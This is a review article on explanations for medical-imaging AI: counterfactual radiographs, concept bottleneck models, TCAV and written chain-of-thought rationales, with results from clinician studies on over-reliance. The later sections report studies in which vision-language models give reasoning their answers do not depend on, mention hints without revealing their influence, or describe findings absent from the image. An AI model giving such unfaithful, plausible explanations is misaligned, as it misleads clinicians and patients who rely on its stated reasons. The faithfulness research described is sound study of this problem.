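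The participants saw 12 radiographs, and the classifier was wrong on half of them. A slider blended each radiograph into its counterfactual or heat map. Participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the AI's answer, and then learned what it was.

People shown counterfactuals predicted the AI's answers much better than people shown either kind of heat map, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They were also better at describing what the AI looked for, which was cloudiness in the lungs, whereas people shown heat maps often named organs or regions such as the abdomen. The counterfactual group was more satisfied with the explanations than either heat-map group. It trusted the AI more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group, whose trust was fairly high even though their predictions were poor.

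However, the prediction task favoured counterfactuals because they reveal the AI's answer. If the altered radiograph is clearer than the original, the AI must have answered "pneumonia", and if it is cloudier, the AI must have answered "normal". Heat maps tend to mark the same parts of the lung in both cases. A ward doctor can already see the AI's answer on the screen, so making it easy to guess gives them no new information.

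The study also can't show whether counterfactuals improve reliance, because participants never had AI advice to accept or reject. It had no group without explanations. Results from laypeople may not carry over to radiologists, who already know that pneumonia looks cloudy. Mertes and colleagues suspect that experts would find their images exaggerated, since the added term pushes the classifier to be certain of the opposite answer. They suggest aiming for just over 50% confidence instead, but had not tested this thoroughly.

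### What two radiologists made of the animations

Cohen and colleagues tested their animations with radiologists, but only two, who had 2 and 12 years of experience. Both reviewed 240 positive predictions by a chest radiograph classifier, half of them false alarms. They saw each prediction twice, once with three traditional heat maps and once with the animation and a heat map of the changes. Each time they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. An ideal explanation would lead them to rate every correct prediction 5 and every false alarm 1.

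Compared with the traditional maps, the animation raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, which was statistically significant. It also raised confidence in false alarms by 0.04 points, which could be chance. The gap in confidence between correct predictions and false alarms widened by about a tenth of a point. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for the false alarms and said the results raised concerns about overconfidence, though some of the false alarms may have been real findings with wrong labels.

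*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks down the results of the same experiment by finding. The animation did best on masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false alarms. For atelectasis, the collapsed lung that the ward doctor is worried about, confidence rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03, respectively. These were the best two of six findings, and each average comes from only about 40 pairs of ratings, so they are better treated as tentative.

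In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), which used another kind of GAN, radiologists also helped assess the images by judging whether the changes were clinically relevant. This is a useful check on the generator, but it doesn't measure clinicians' reliance on the AI.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, and fewer right ones

An experiment that did measure over-reliance used written counterfactuals. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth. Participants gave their own score and then saw the AI's. In one condition, they also saw a chart of the three most important movement features. In the other, they saw the chart and text describing how those features would have to change, such as a smaller elbow movement, for the AI to give a different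 score.

Each participant judged eight cases in each condition, and the AI was wrong on five of them. The table shows how many more AI answers participants rejected when they had the counterfactual text. The percentages are shares of the wrong or right AI answers that each group saw.

| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Additional wrong answers rejected | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
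| Additional right answers rejected | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

Lee and Chew emphasise the fall in over-reliance, which is impressive for the laypeople. But the therapists became more sceptical of right and wrong answers by almost the same amount. The text seems to have made them doubt the AI in general without making them much better at spotting its mistakes.

Doubting the AI in general helped here because the AI was wrong most of the time. If the same rates held elsewhere, the counterfactual text would help therapists only when the AI is right in less than about 52% of cases, and laypeople only when it is right in less than about 81%. Both limits are rough because there were so few participants, but hospitals would want an AI that is right in well over 52% of cases.

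The extra scrutiny also slowed therapists down, from 49 seconds per case without the text to 70 with it. Participants as a whole rated the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and their trust in the AI fell from 74 to 45 out of 100. The lower trust better matched the AI's accuracy, which was three right answers out of eight.

Counterfactuals can increase people's reliance on an AI rather than their scepticism. In an experiment outside medical imaging, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactuals giving a range of values made people rely on the AI more than no explanation did, while those giving a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when participants couldn't see some of the key features. An altered radiograph resembles the single-value kind because it shows only one of many ways to change the answer.

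### How a counterfactual can mislead

The generator may change things that the classifier ignores. Suppose healthy people in the training set rarely have monitoring leads. A GAN that makes the woman's radiograph look healthy may remove her lead along with the haze, even if the classifier never used the lead. The doctor would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used it. If the classifier is included in the GAN's training, as Mertes and colleagues did, the changes together usually flip the answer, but some may still contribute nothing. A developer can check by restoring the changed regions one at a time and seeing whether the classifier's score moves.

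The altered anatomy may also be impossible. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) criticises the implausible results of methods that cover a feature with preset values. The older retinal method, which ophthalmologists spotted so easily, hid lesions under artificial blood vessels. Diffusion models reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used a strong penalty for departing from the original image, traces of the lesions remained in some "healthy" images. A weak penalty removed the lesions but also changed the blood vessels.

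One remedy is to build measurements into the generator. *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* describes a diffusion model that alters the shape of vertebrae and discs by specified amounts without changing the rest of the image. The classifier's disease probability rose steadily as the abnormality became more severe.

Greater realism can remove the clumsy artefacts that alert clinicians to a faulty explanation. A diffusion model can make almost any change look plausible, and Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, caution that plausible but unfaithful explanations may produce misplaced confidence.

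Clinicians can also misread altered images. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 42 medical students and doctors real and generated radiographs of healthy lungs, pneumonia and pleural effusion. The participants diagnosed the generated radiographs less accurately. In another task, they chose which of two images of the same patient was real. When the real image showed an effusion and the altered one pneumonia, the more confident participants did worse. The study was about teaching and involved no AI advice, but a doctor who misreads an altered image will also misread an explanation that relies on it.

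Finally, even a perfectly faithful counterfactual can make a wrong prediction look well founded. If the woman has a collapsed lung, the AI's "pneumonia" is wrong, but the haze would still fade and the score would still fall, as they should. The doctor would see that the AI had responded to a real abnormality in the lung. This may be why the two radiologists found false alarms so hard to recognise. A counterfactual aimed at "collapsed lung" would be a better test, but the animations the radiologists saw mainly faded the finding the AI had reported.

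### Exposing an irrelevant cue

Counterfactuals are more convincing when the AI has relied on something other than disease. The classifier in Cohen and colleagues' study sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass. In the animation, the port shrank as the score fell, which made the mistake obvious. A heat map over the same spot would not have shown whether the AI was responding to the port or to a shadow beside it.

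One of the radiologists also became sure that the classifier sometimes reported a pneumothorax just because the patient had a chest tube. Heat maps have exposed the same error in another network, so finding it doesn't require a counterfactual. The animations worked poorly for pneumothorax. Cohen and colleagues think the 224-pixel images were too coarse to show the fine line at the edge of the lung. If so, the classifier couldn't have detected that line, and the animations couldn't have faded it.

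Developers can also use the method to compare models. Because the autoencoder stays the same, differences between two animations of the same radiograph come from the classifiers. On one radiograph of an enlarged heart, one classifier responded mostly to one side of the heart and another responded to both. Cohen and colleagues also think counterfactuals could help when nobody knows in advance which features the AI should use, as with a model that predicts from a chest radiograph whether a patient will die within five years. But clinicians then have no textbook sign to compare with the change, and can recognise an irrelevant cue only if it is as obvious as a port.

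## Do explanations in clinical concepts help?

With a counterfactual image, the doctor has to work out what has changed and whether it matters. A concept-based explanation instead names specific features that the doctor can check. For the woman on the ward, it might list haze in the lower right lung and no loss of lung volume, which is roughly how a radiologist would argue for pneumonia over a collapsed lung.

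### A diagnosis made only from named features

The strictest design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built by splitting a classifier into two stages. The first stage, $g$, turns the image $x$ into a score for each named feature. The second, $f$, turns those scores into the prediction:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

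The second stage never receives the image, so nothing can affect the diagnosis without passing through the scores.

Suppose the model has only two features, haze ($h$) and lost lung volume ($v$), each scored from 0 to 1, and its second stage computes

$$p(\text{pneumonia}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -1 + 3h - 4v$$

For the woman's radiograph, the first stage gives $h = 0.9$ and $v = 0.05$, so $z$ is 1.5 and the probability of pneumonia is 0.82. But the doctor notices a raised diaphragm and crowded ribs, which show that the lung has lost volume and the score of 0.05 is wrong. The doctor changes $v$ to 1, which lowers $z$ to −2.3 and the probability to 0.09.

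A Grad-CAM map could not have led to this correction, because it leaves out evidence against the diagnosis. The bottleneck model lists lost volume even when it predicts there is none.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis study. The model scored ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then graded the arthritis from 0 to 3. Its typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade, depending on how they trained it, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where the best bottleneck model got 19.9% wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%.

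When the researchers replaced the scores of just two knee features with the correct values, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, a program, not a radiologist, made these corrections by copying them from the dataset's labels. A doctor will sometimes change a score that was right, and the model will then use the wrong score. If the woman's lung had not lost volume, the same edit would have turned a good prediction of 0.82 into a bad one of 0.09.

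Busy clinicians also can't check every feature, and some are hardly worth checking. Raising the haze score from 0.9 to 1, for example, would move the woman's probability only from 0.82 to 0.86. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) limits how many features the person may correct for each image. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that choosing the features well could cut the error more than tenfold compared with the existing approach, for the same number of corrections. They also warned that common ways of making corrections raise problems of reliability and fairness. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert the second stage into a set of small decision trees, which show how features combine and which ones a person should check first.

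### Testing a finished model for a concept

Most medical image AI has no concept bottleneck. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests whether a trained network is sensitive to a concept it was not trained to identify.

To test for lost lung volume, a researcher collects radiographs that show it and others that don't, runs them all through the network, and records the responses in one of its layers. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of responses. The direction that leads from "without" to "with" is the concept activation vector, $v_C$. For each pneumonia radiograph, with layer responses $a$, the researcher computes how the pneumonia score $s$ would change if the responses moved slightly in that direction:

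$$S = \nabla s(a)\cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of pneumonia radiographs for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 12 of 100 radiographs, lost volume usually makes this network less likely to predict pneumonia, as it should.

This is a global explanation, so it doesn't show the ward doctor whether the network detected the lost volume in this patient. For this reason, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) rejects such dataset-level analyses for diagnostic support, but it notes that Lucieri and colleagues have adapted concept vectors to explain predictions for single skin lesions.

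The doctor also can't correct anything. Shifting the network's responses along the vector may change other concepts too. A network that has already been trained may also not represent the concept well. When Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read the ten knee features out of an ordinary network, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

### Where the names fail

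A bottleneck model needs labels for every feature as well as for the diagnosis. To build their melanoma model, Chanda and colleagues had 14 dermatologists mark features on 3,611 skin images, and one of them went through every image. Feature labels can partly make up for this extra work by reducing the number of images needed for training. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the images did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them.

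A less obvious problem is concept leakage, in which a concept's score also carries information about something else. Suppose the first stage gives haze a score of 0.90 when a monitoring lead is present and 0.91 when it isn't. A doctor would read both as definite haze, but a flexible second stage can learn to treat them differently. The lead then affects the diagnosis, but its effect is labelled as haze.

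The risk depends on the training. If the second stage learns from people's feature labels, it never encounters such hidden signals, so it doesn't learn to use them. If both stages learn together, with little penalty for inaccurate features, the first stage can learn scores that help predict the diagnosis but don't match the features. Koh and colleagues trained one knee model this way, and replacing its scores with the correct values made its predictions slightly worse. A radiologist's corrections would therefore have done harm. The model whose second stage learned from people's labels avoided this risk, but it was slightly less accurate than the others when no scores were corrected.

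Even without leakage, the first stage can detect a feature from the wrong evidence, just as some networks recognise a pneumothorax from the chest tube used to treat it. Testing may not expose the shortcut if the test patients come from the same wards as the training patients. Koh and colleagues simulated this problem with bird photographs, pairing each species with one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The bottleneck models misclassified about 48% of the birds and the ordinary network 63%, so predicting named features first reduced the problem but did not remove it.

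A developer therefore needs to measure how often a model picks the right attribute separately from how often it gets the diagnosis right. *FunnyNodules* (2025) provides artificial lung nodules for this purpose. The true attributes of each nodule are known, whereas with real scans a developer can only compare the model's answers with readers' opinions.

### Features without hand labelling

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so they can describe an image, or score how well a phrase like "irregular border" fits it, without anyone having labelled borders on the training images.

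*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of scores with a caption, and a text classifier chooses the category from the caption alone. The experimenters took test images from the 20 categories that the classifier most often got wrong and added one phrase to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the image collection, including a rise from 60.6% to 72.8% for flower photographs.

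However, the added phrase was the one most characteristic of the correct category, so whoever chose it already knew the answer, and a doctor who knew the answer wouldn't need the AI. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier uses its caption, but weak evidence that a person could correct it in practice.

Without labels, nobody can measure how often the model is right about a feature such as irregular lesion borders, either. A hospital would want clinicians to label at least a test set, which is much less work than labelling thousands of training images.

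### What 46 clinicians found useful

Few researchers have tested concept-based explanations with clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues list six such studies in their review, including three that used TCAV and two that used concept bottlenecks. In one, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to heat maps for clinical relevance. In another, seven readers of prostate MRI scored scans more accurately with the explanations, but they could also interact with them.

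The largest of the six evaluations, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tests an AI that judges whether an ultrasound image of the fetal head, abdomen or thigh bone is good enough for measuring growth. The AI first outlines the anatomy, then scores properties such as symmetry, magnification and whether the operator could place the measuring points correctly, and uses these to decide whether the image meets the standard. These concepts explain the decision and can help the operator get a better image. For example, an operator who learns that the head is asymmetrical can tilt the probe and try again.

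Forty-six clinicians from six Danish hospitals each reviewed 12 images with the AI's output. They rated the concept explanations useful in 75.0% of cases and the outlines in 72.4%. Trainees found the explanations useful less often (67%) than experts did (80%). Operators most need feedback when the image is poor, but participants tended to rate it as less useful then.

Two experts separately checked the explanations for 120 images and agreed with 74.2% of them. The AI's overall accuracy was 96.3%, but that figure includes unrelated images, such as spines and placentas, which the model always recognised. When it accepted a view of the head as standard, it was right only 57% of the time.

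Nobody measured whether the explanations led to better scans, and the 46 clinicians couldn't change a concept score they disagreed with. They also made no diagnoses and had no AI advice to accept or reject, so the evaluation can't show that concept-based methods support well-calibrated diagnosis without making clinicians complacent. Ud Din and colleagues, however, cite it as evidence for that claim.

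### Melanoma in the dermatologist's own terms

Chanda and colleagues' melanoma experiment did measure decisions. Their AI looks for features from a list that dermatologists approved, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features of melanoma, and otherwise diagnoses a nevus, an ordinary mole. The diagnosis depends only on this count, so the model is a true bottleneck with little room for leakage.

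The 116 clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions first on their own, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation of it. The explanation named the features the AI had detected, outlined them on the image and gave the AI's confidence. The same AI gave the same diagnoses in the last two phases.

| | Alone | With the AI's diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
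|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis clearly made the clinicians more accurate. The explanation raised their accuracy by another 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But it also produced statistically significant increases in their confidence in their own diagnoses (about 12%) and their trust in the AI (about 18%).

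The small rise in overall agreement was also significant. Agreement with wrong advice rose twice as much, but that rise was not significant because there were fewer such cases. The AI was right on 81% of its test images. If the same was true of the images the clinicians saw, their agreement with correct advice rose only from about 80% to 82%, and the gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice narrowed from about 17 points to 14. This is weak evidence of harm, but it does not support the idea that clinical vocabulary helped the clinicians catch errors.

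Experience made some difference to how much the explanations helped. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussion of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained more from them. Those who rarely practised dermoscopy did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added, perhaps because they couldn't reliably recognise the features listed.

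### The eye-tracking study

A follow-up study had a better result for accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% when the dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013). The difference is about one more correct image for every two dermatologists. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

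The researchers suggest several reasons why accuracy rose this time. The AI was better, the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence or trust, and the display showed only the explanation in which the AI was most confident. The earlier version had listed every feature the AI detected, even those it was unsure about.

But the dermatologists always used the plain AI first, then saw the same images in the same order with explanations at least two weeks later. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly. Some of the gain could still come from seeing the images again or getting used to the task, and only a comparison group that saw the plain diagnosis twice could rule that out.

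The new AI was also no longer a bottleneck, because the researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features so that they could train it on images without feature labels. The network computes both from the same image, but the features don't determine the diagnosis, so correcting a feature would not change the diagnosis. The one significant gain in accuracy therefore came from the design whose explanations there is less reason to think are faithful.

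The dermatologists' eyes settled on more points per image when they disagreed with the AI. With the plain diagnosis, they settled on 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, both figures rose, to 16.7 and 22.7. On images where the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations, so there was no sign that a wrong explanation prompted extra scrutiny.

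### Six radiologists and a model that was wrong half the time

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) showed six radiologists 36 lung nodules on CT, each with an AI's estimate of how likely it was to be cancer. They deliberately made the estimate wrong for half of the nodules. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the estimate. For another 12, they also saw scores for features such as how round, sharp-edged or spiky the nodule was. For the last 12, each score came with a prototype of that feature.

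When the AI was right, the radiologists were most accurate with both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, they were least accurate with both, while scores alone left their accuracy about the same as no explanation. Their confidence in the AI's correct estimates was fairly high whether or not it explained them. Their confidence in its wrong estimates tended to rise as the explanations grew. (Ud Din and colleagues' summary, that the explanations raised confidence in right and wrong predictions alike, is therefore kinder to the explanations than the original results.)

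These are only tendencies, because the study had just six radiologists and six wrong estimates per format. Each format also had its own set of nodules, and one set may have been harder. The radiologists saw a single slice of each nodule instead of the full scan, which may have made them more willing to defer to the AI.

A radiologist can check a score of 4 out of 5 for a sharp margin against the nodule, whereas a picture of another sharp-edged nodule may make the claim more persuasive without making it easier to test. Five of the six radiologists said the scores had helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes, which is consistent with their results.

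### Easier to check, or easier to accept?

Only the 2024 melanoma experiment and the nodule study address this directly, because both report what clinicians did when the AI was wrong, with and without the explanation. Neither found that naming features helped clinicians reject wrong advice. The ultrasound ratings and the gastroenterologists' preferences can't distinguish between the two possibilities. Accuracy improved in the eye-tracking study, but the published results don't show how much of the gain came from following correct advice and how much from overruling wrong advice.

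The melanoma experiment also suggests why explanations in familiar terms can be persuasive. When a clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician tended to trust the AI more if it had named the same features (a correlation of 0.23). The added trust is reasonable if shared reasons are a sign of a correct diagnosis, but the clinician and the AI can also both be wrong about the same feature.

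Disagreement about features, however, gives a dermatologist little reason to conclude that the AI is mistaken, because clinicians often disagree about features with each other too. On a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical lists), pairs of clinicians looking at the same lesion scored 0.28 on average, and clinicians paired with the AI scored 0.27. Chanda and colleagues describe the AI as strongly aligned with clinicians, and it did match them about as well as they matched each other, but both scores are low.

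Participants couldn't check some of the named features. Many rejected the AI's most common explanation for a mole, "melanoma simulator", which means roughly that the lesion resembles a melanoma but isn't one. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images already knew the diagnoses and had used the term for most of the moles.

Named features should do better when clinicians agree on them and the AI has misjudged one. The woman's radiograph is such a case, because her raised diaphragm shows that "no lost volume" is false. If the AI had scored both features correctly but she had a third condition that also causes haze, the doctor would have found no error in the list and had more reason to accept the wrong diagnosis. Neither the melanoma experiment nor the nodule study reported these two kinds of error separately, so harm on the second kind could hide an advantage on the first.

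## Does written, step-by-step reasoning help?

A written rationale gives the clinician features to check and the argument that connects them to the diagnosis, which a list of features leaves out. For the woman on the ward, it might read: "Patchy haze in the right lower lung. The diaphragm is at its normal height and the lung has kept its volume, so collapse is unlikely. Findings favour pneumonia." The doctor can compare each sentence with the radiograph and, if the diaphragm is raised, would notice that the second is false.

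### Reasons after the answer, and before it

Vision-language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model chooses each token based on the image, the question and everything written so far. An explanation can therefore influence the answer only if the model writes it before the answer.

In the model that Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built for *Fool Me Once?*, the answer comes first. A convolutional network turns the chest radiograph into 1,024 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells and computes a diagnosis from them. A text generator then receives the same feature maps and the chosen diagnosis, and writes a justification in the style of the radiology reports it was trained on. If $x$ is the image, $a$ the diagnosis and $r$ the rationale, the generator samples from

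$$p(r \mid x, a)$$

The rationale can't have affected the diagnosis, which was already fixed. If the classifier had reported pneumonia because of a monitoring lead, the generator would probably still have written about haze, because radiologists usually mention haze when they describe pneumonia.

A chain-of-thought explanation is meant to work the other way round. The model writes its steps, and they become part of the input for the answer:

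$$p(r, a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

The steps can now influence the answer, but they don't have to, because the model also receives the image. Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.82 after writing that the lung has kept its volume, and someone edits that step to say the lung has lost volume. If the probability drops to 0.10, the model was using the step, but if it stays at 0.82, the step made no difference.

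In *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Zhang, Langlotz and colleagues (2026) trained CheXOne, a model that writes its reasoning steps before its answer. They started with a small general-purpose model and trained it on 14.7 million samples, over 4 million of which included reasoning. Another language model had written that reasoning after receiving the question, the correct answer and the radiologist's report, so CheXOne first learned to reason from justifications of answers that were already known.

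In the second stage, reinforcement learning, CheXOne made several attempts at each question, a program scored them, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. This raised accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs from 89.2% to 96.2%. The finished model got 94.7% right when it answered without writing any steps, so writing them added only 1.5 percentage points.

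### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, ran the editing test on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Each model answered about 500 mostly yes-or-no questions about radiology images and gave its reasoning. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, and worked out what answer the edited text implied. Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the original reasoning with the edited text and let the medical model finish its response.

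LLaVA-Med switched to the answer implied by the edited reasoning 73.5% of the time, and MedGemma 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing any clinical fact altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, so the switches were mostly responses to the edited detail. But LLaVA-Med kept its original answer 24% of the time and MedGemma 38%, although the reasoning now pointed to a different one. In those cases, a clinician who checked the edited detail would have checked something the answer didn't depend on.

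The models followed edits that swapped left and right much less often than edits about whether a finding was present. LLaVA-Med switched its answer after 17% of the left-right edits and 86% of the presence edits, and MedGemma after 47% and 74%. The left-right percentages are based on only 29 edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but mistakes about sides can lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

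An answer can follow the text and still be wrong. The edited details often contradicted the image, and the models followed them anyway. When Bhowal and Mahanta presented the edited text to MedGemma as evidence, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. If a model mistakenly writes early on that the woman's lung has kept its volume, that statement can determine the diagnosis, and the explanation would then be faithful to the model's reasoning but wrong about the radiograph.

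The results also depend on the method. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer only 16% of the time when the prompt introduced the edited text as the model's "own earlier finding". Inserting text directly into a model's reasoning requires access to the model, which outsiders don't have for products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* therefore tests the medical reasoning of three such systems by changing their inputs and observing their outputs.

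In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) also changed the input. They gave six models hints about a chest radiograph, such as an invented radiologist's opinion or a bounding box, and checked whether the explanations revealed the hint's influence. Accurate answers often came with poor explanations, and text hints changed the explanations more than image hints did. Some explanations mentioned a hint without really using it.

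*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that models given only text were about as accurate as many models that also received the radiograph, although only models that used the image performed as well as radiologists. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) asked four models to interpret a chest radiograph step by step but did not supply one, and all four reported abnormal findings every time.

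Sharma and colleagues also blacked out the part of the radiograph that showed the disease. MedGemma 1.5 still reported the disease in 47% of cases overall, and in 71% of pneumonia cases and 71% of collapsed-lung cases. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general-purpose model, did so in 20% of cases. Some of these reports may have been legitimate, since a collapsed lung can also shift structures outside the blacked-out area. But a model may also describe haze in the right lower lung only because such descriptions usually accompany the word "pneumonia".

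### Tying each step to a place in the image

One remedy is to train models on reasoning that refers to specific image regions. For *S-Chain* (2025), Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues had experts annotate 12,000 medical images with boxes that link regions to reasoning steps. Models trained on these links matched their text to the image better.

*CheXthought* is much larger, with 103,592 reasoning traces from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. They talked through chest radiographs while dragging a cursor over the areas they were discussing, and software matched the cursor's positions to their words. A typical trace has 117 words and 66 cursor positions. Unlike eye tracking, the cursor records where people deliberately pointed.

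Three other radiologists compared these traces with reasoning from AI models on 300 radiographs, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human traces averaged 4.81, compared with 4.14 for GPT 5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma 1.5 and 3.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. The general-purpose models were particularly poor at locating disease. On abnormal radiographs, GPT 5.2 scored 3.42 for location and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.96.

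Sharma and colleagues then trained copies of one model on the same radiographs with different texts. Accuracy on images from two other collections was 52.3% after training on the radiologists' reasoning, 50.5% after training on ordinary radiology reports, and 25.0% after training on reasoning written by GPT 5.2. Adding the cursor positions raised accuracy to 62.7%.

The cursor positions also improved the ratings for location, but they didn't bring the model's Grad-CAM maps any closer to where radiologists had pointed. The average correlation was 0.08 without the cursor positions and about zero with them. Grad-CAM is an imperfect measure, but these results suggest that a model can learn to name the right place in its text without relying more on that part of the image.

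Radiologists often disagree, so their reasoning is an imperfect standard for models to learn from. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.92 on whether a pneumothorax was present but only 0.30 on pneumonia.

### What ratings of the reasoning measure

Zhang and colleagues had five radiologists rate CheXOne's reasoning on a scale from −10 to 10. It averaged 4.9 for describing the image accurately and 4.3 for what the researchers called causal support. The radiologists judged whether the reasoning supported the answer, but they couldn't see whether it had produced the answer, so a persuasive justification written afterwards could score just as well.

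In an automatic check, however, only 17% of the findings and body parts mentioned in CheXOne's reasoning also appeared in the radiologist's report. The other 83% weren't necessarily wrong, because reports leave out many intermediate observations.

Zhang and colleagues also measured self-consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer when it generates its reasoning afresh. With $K$ possible answers, of which answer $i$ comes up in a share $p_i$ of the attempts, the score is

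$$S = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

The score ranges from 0, when the attempts are spread evenly over all the answers, to 1, when every attempt gives the same answer. It is useful for spotting unstable answers, but a model whose answers didn't depend on its reasoning at all could still score 1.

CheXOne did save residents time in a study with 11 radiologists. The five residents took an average of 65 seconds to edit a report drafted by CheXOne, compared with 179 seconds to write one themselves. The six senior radiologists took about as long to review CheXOne's drafts as to review residents' reports. In a blind comparison, they preferred CheXOne's draft in 30% of cases and the resident's in 45%, and considered the two equal in the rest.

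The CheXOne study tested draft reports, not reasoning shown as an explanation. Senior radiologists corrected the content of 47% of CheXOne's drafts, close to the 45% for residents' reports, but the researchers didn't measure how many errors remained in the final versions. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) did show radiologists a model's full reasoning. It reports that the reasoning helped them check for errors, saved time and raised their confidence, though higher confidence is welcome only when the AI is right.

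### Text, heat map or both

Kayser and colleagues measured how clinicians respond to written rationales when the AI is wrong. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 radiographs. The AI suggested one finding for each radiograph and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 radiographs, with a Grad-CAM heat map for 20, with a written rationale for 20, and with both for 20.

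Averaged over all the radiographs, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four formats. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. Text alone made them agree with the AI more often overall (67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% for the other formats). This helped on some radiographs where the AI was right, so text alone might do relatively better with a more accurate AI.

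Participants ranked text first on average, even though it was the risky format, and ranked heat maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI was much less accurate with heat maps than with text, although the same classifier made all the predictions. Similarly, physicians in the earlier survey preferred a written report with a box and still accepted many false diagnoses.

Adding a heat map may have helped because it gave participants something to compare with the text. If the rationale describes the right lower lung and the map highlights the heart, they have reason for doubt. But agreement between two displays can be falsely reassuring. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged prices with an AI that used photographs and specifications. They followed its advice more often when they could see that the two sources agreed, although the advice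 was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. Seeing the sources disagree didn't change people's decisions.

### Good explanations for wrong advice

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Kayser and colleagues used these ratings to sort the cases into four combinations, each shown here with an example from the study.

| | AI's advice is wrong | AI's advice is right |
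|---|---|---|
| **Explanation has a low rating** | Revealing: the AI wrongly reports a collapsed lung, and the poor explanation exposes the mistake | Confusing: the AI correctly reports aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but the poor explanation puts clinicians off |
| **Explanation has a high rating** | Misleading: the AI wrongly reports bleeding in the lung, and the good explanation wins clinicians over | Convincing: the AI correctly reports pneumonia and explains it well |

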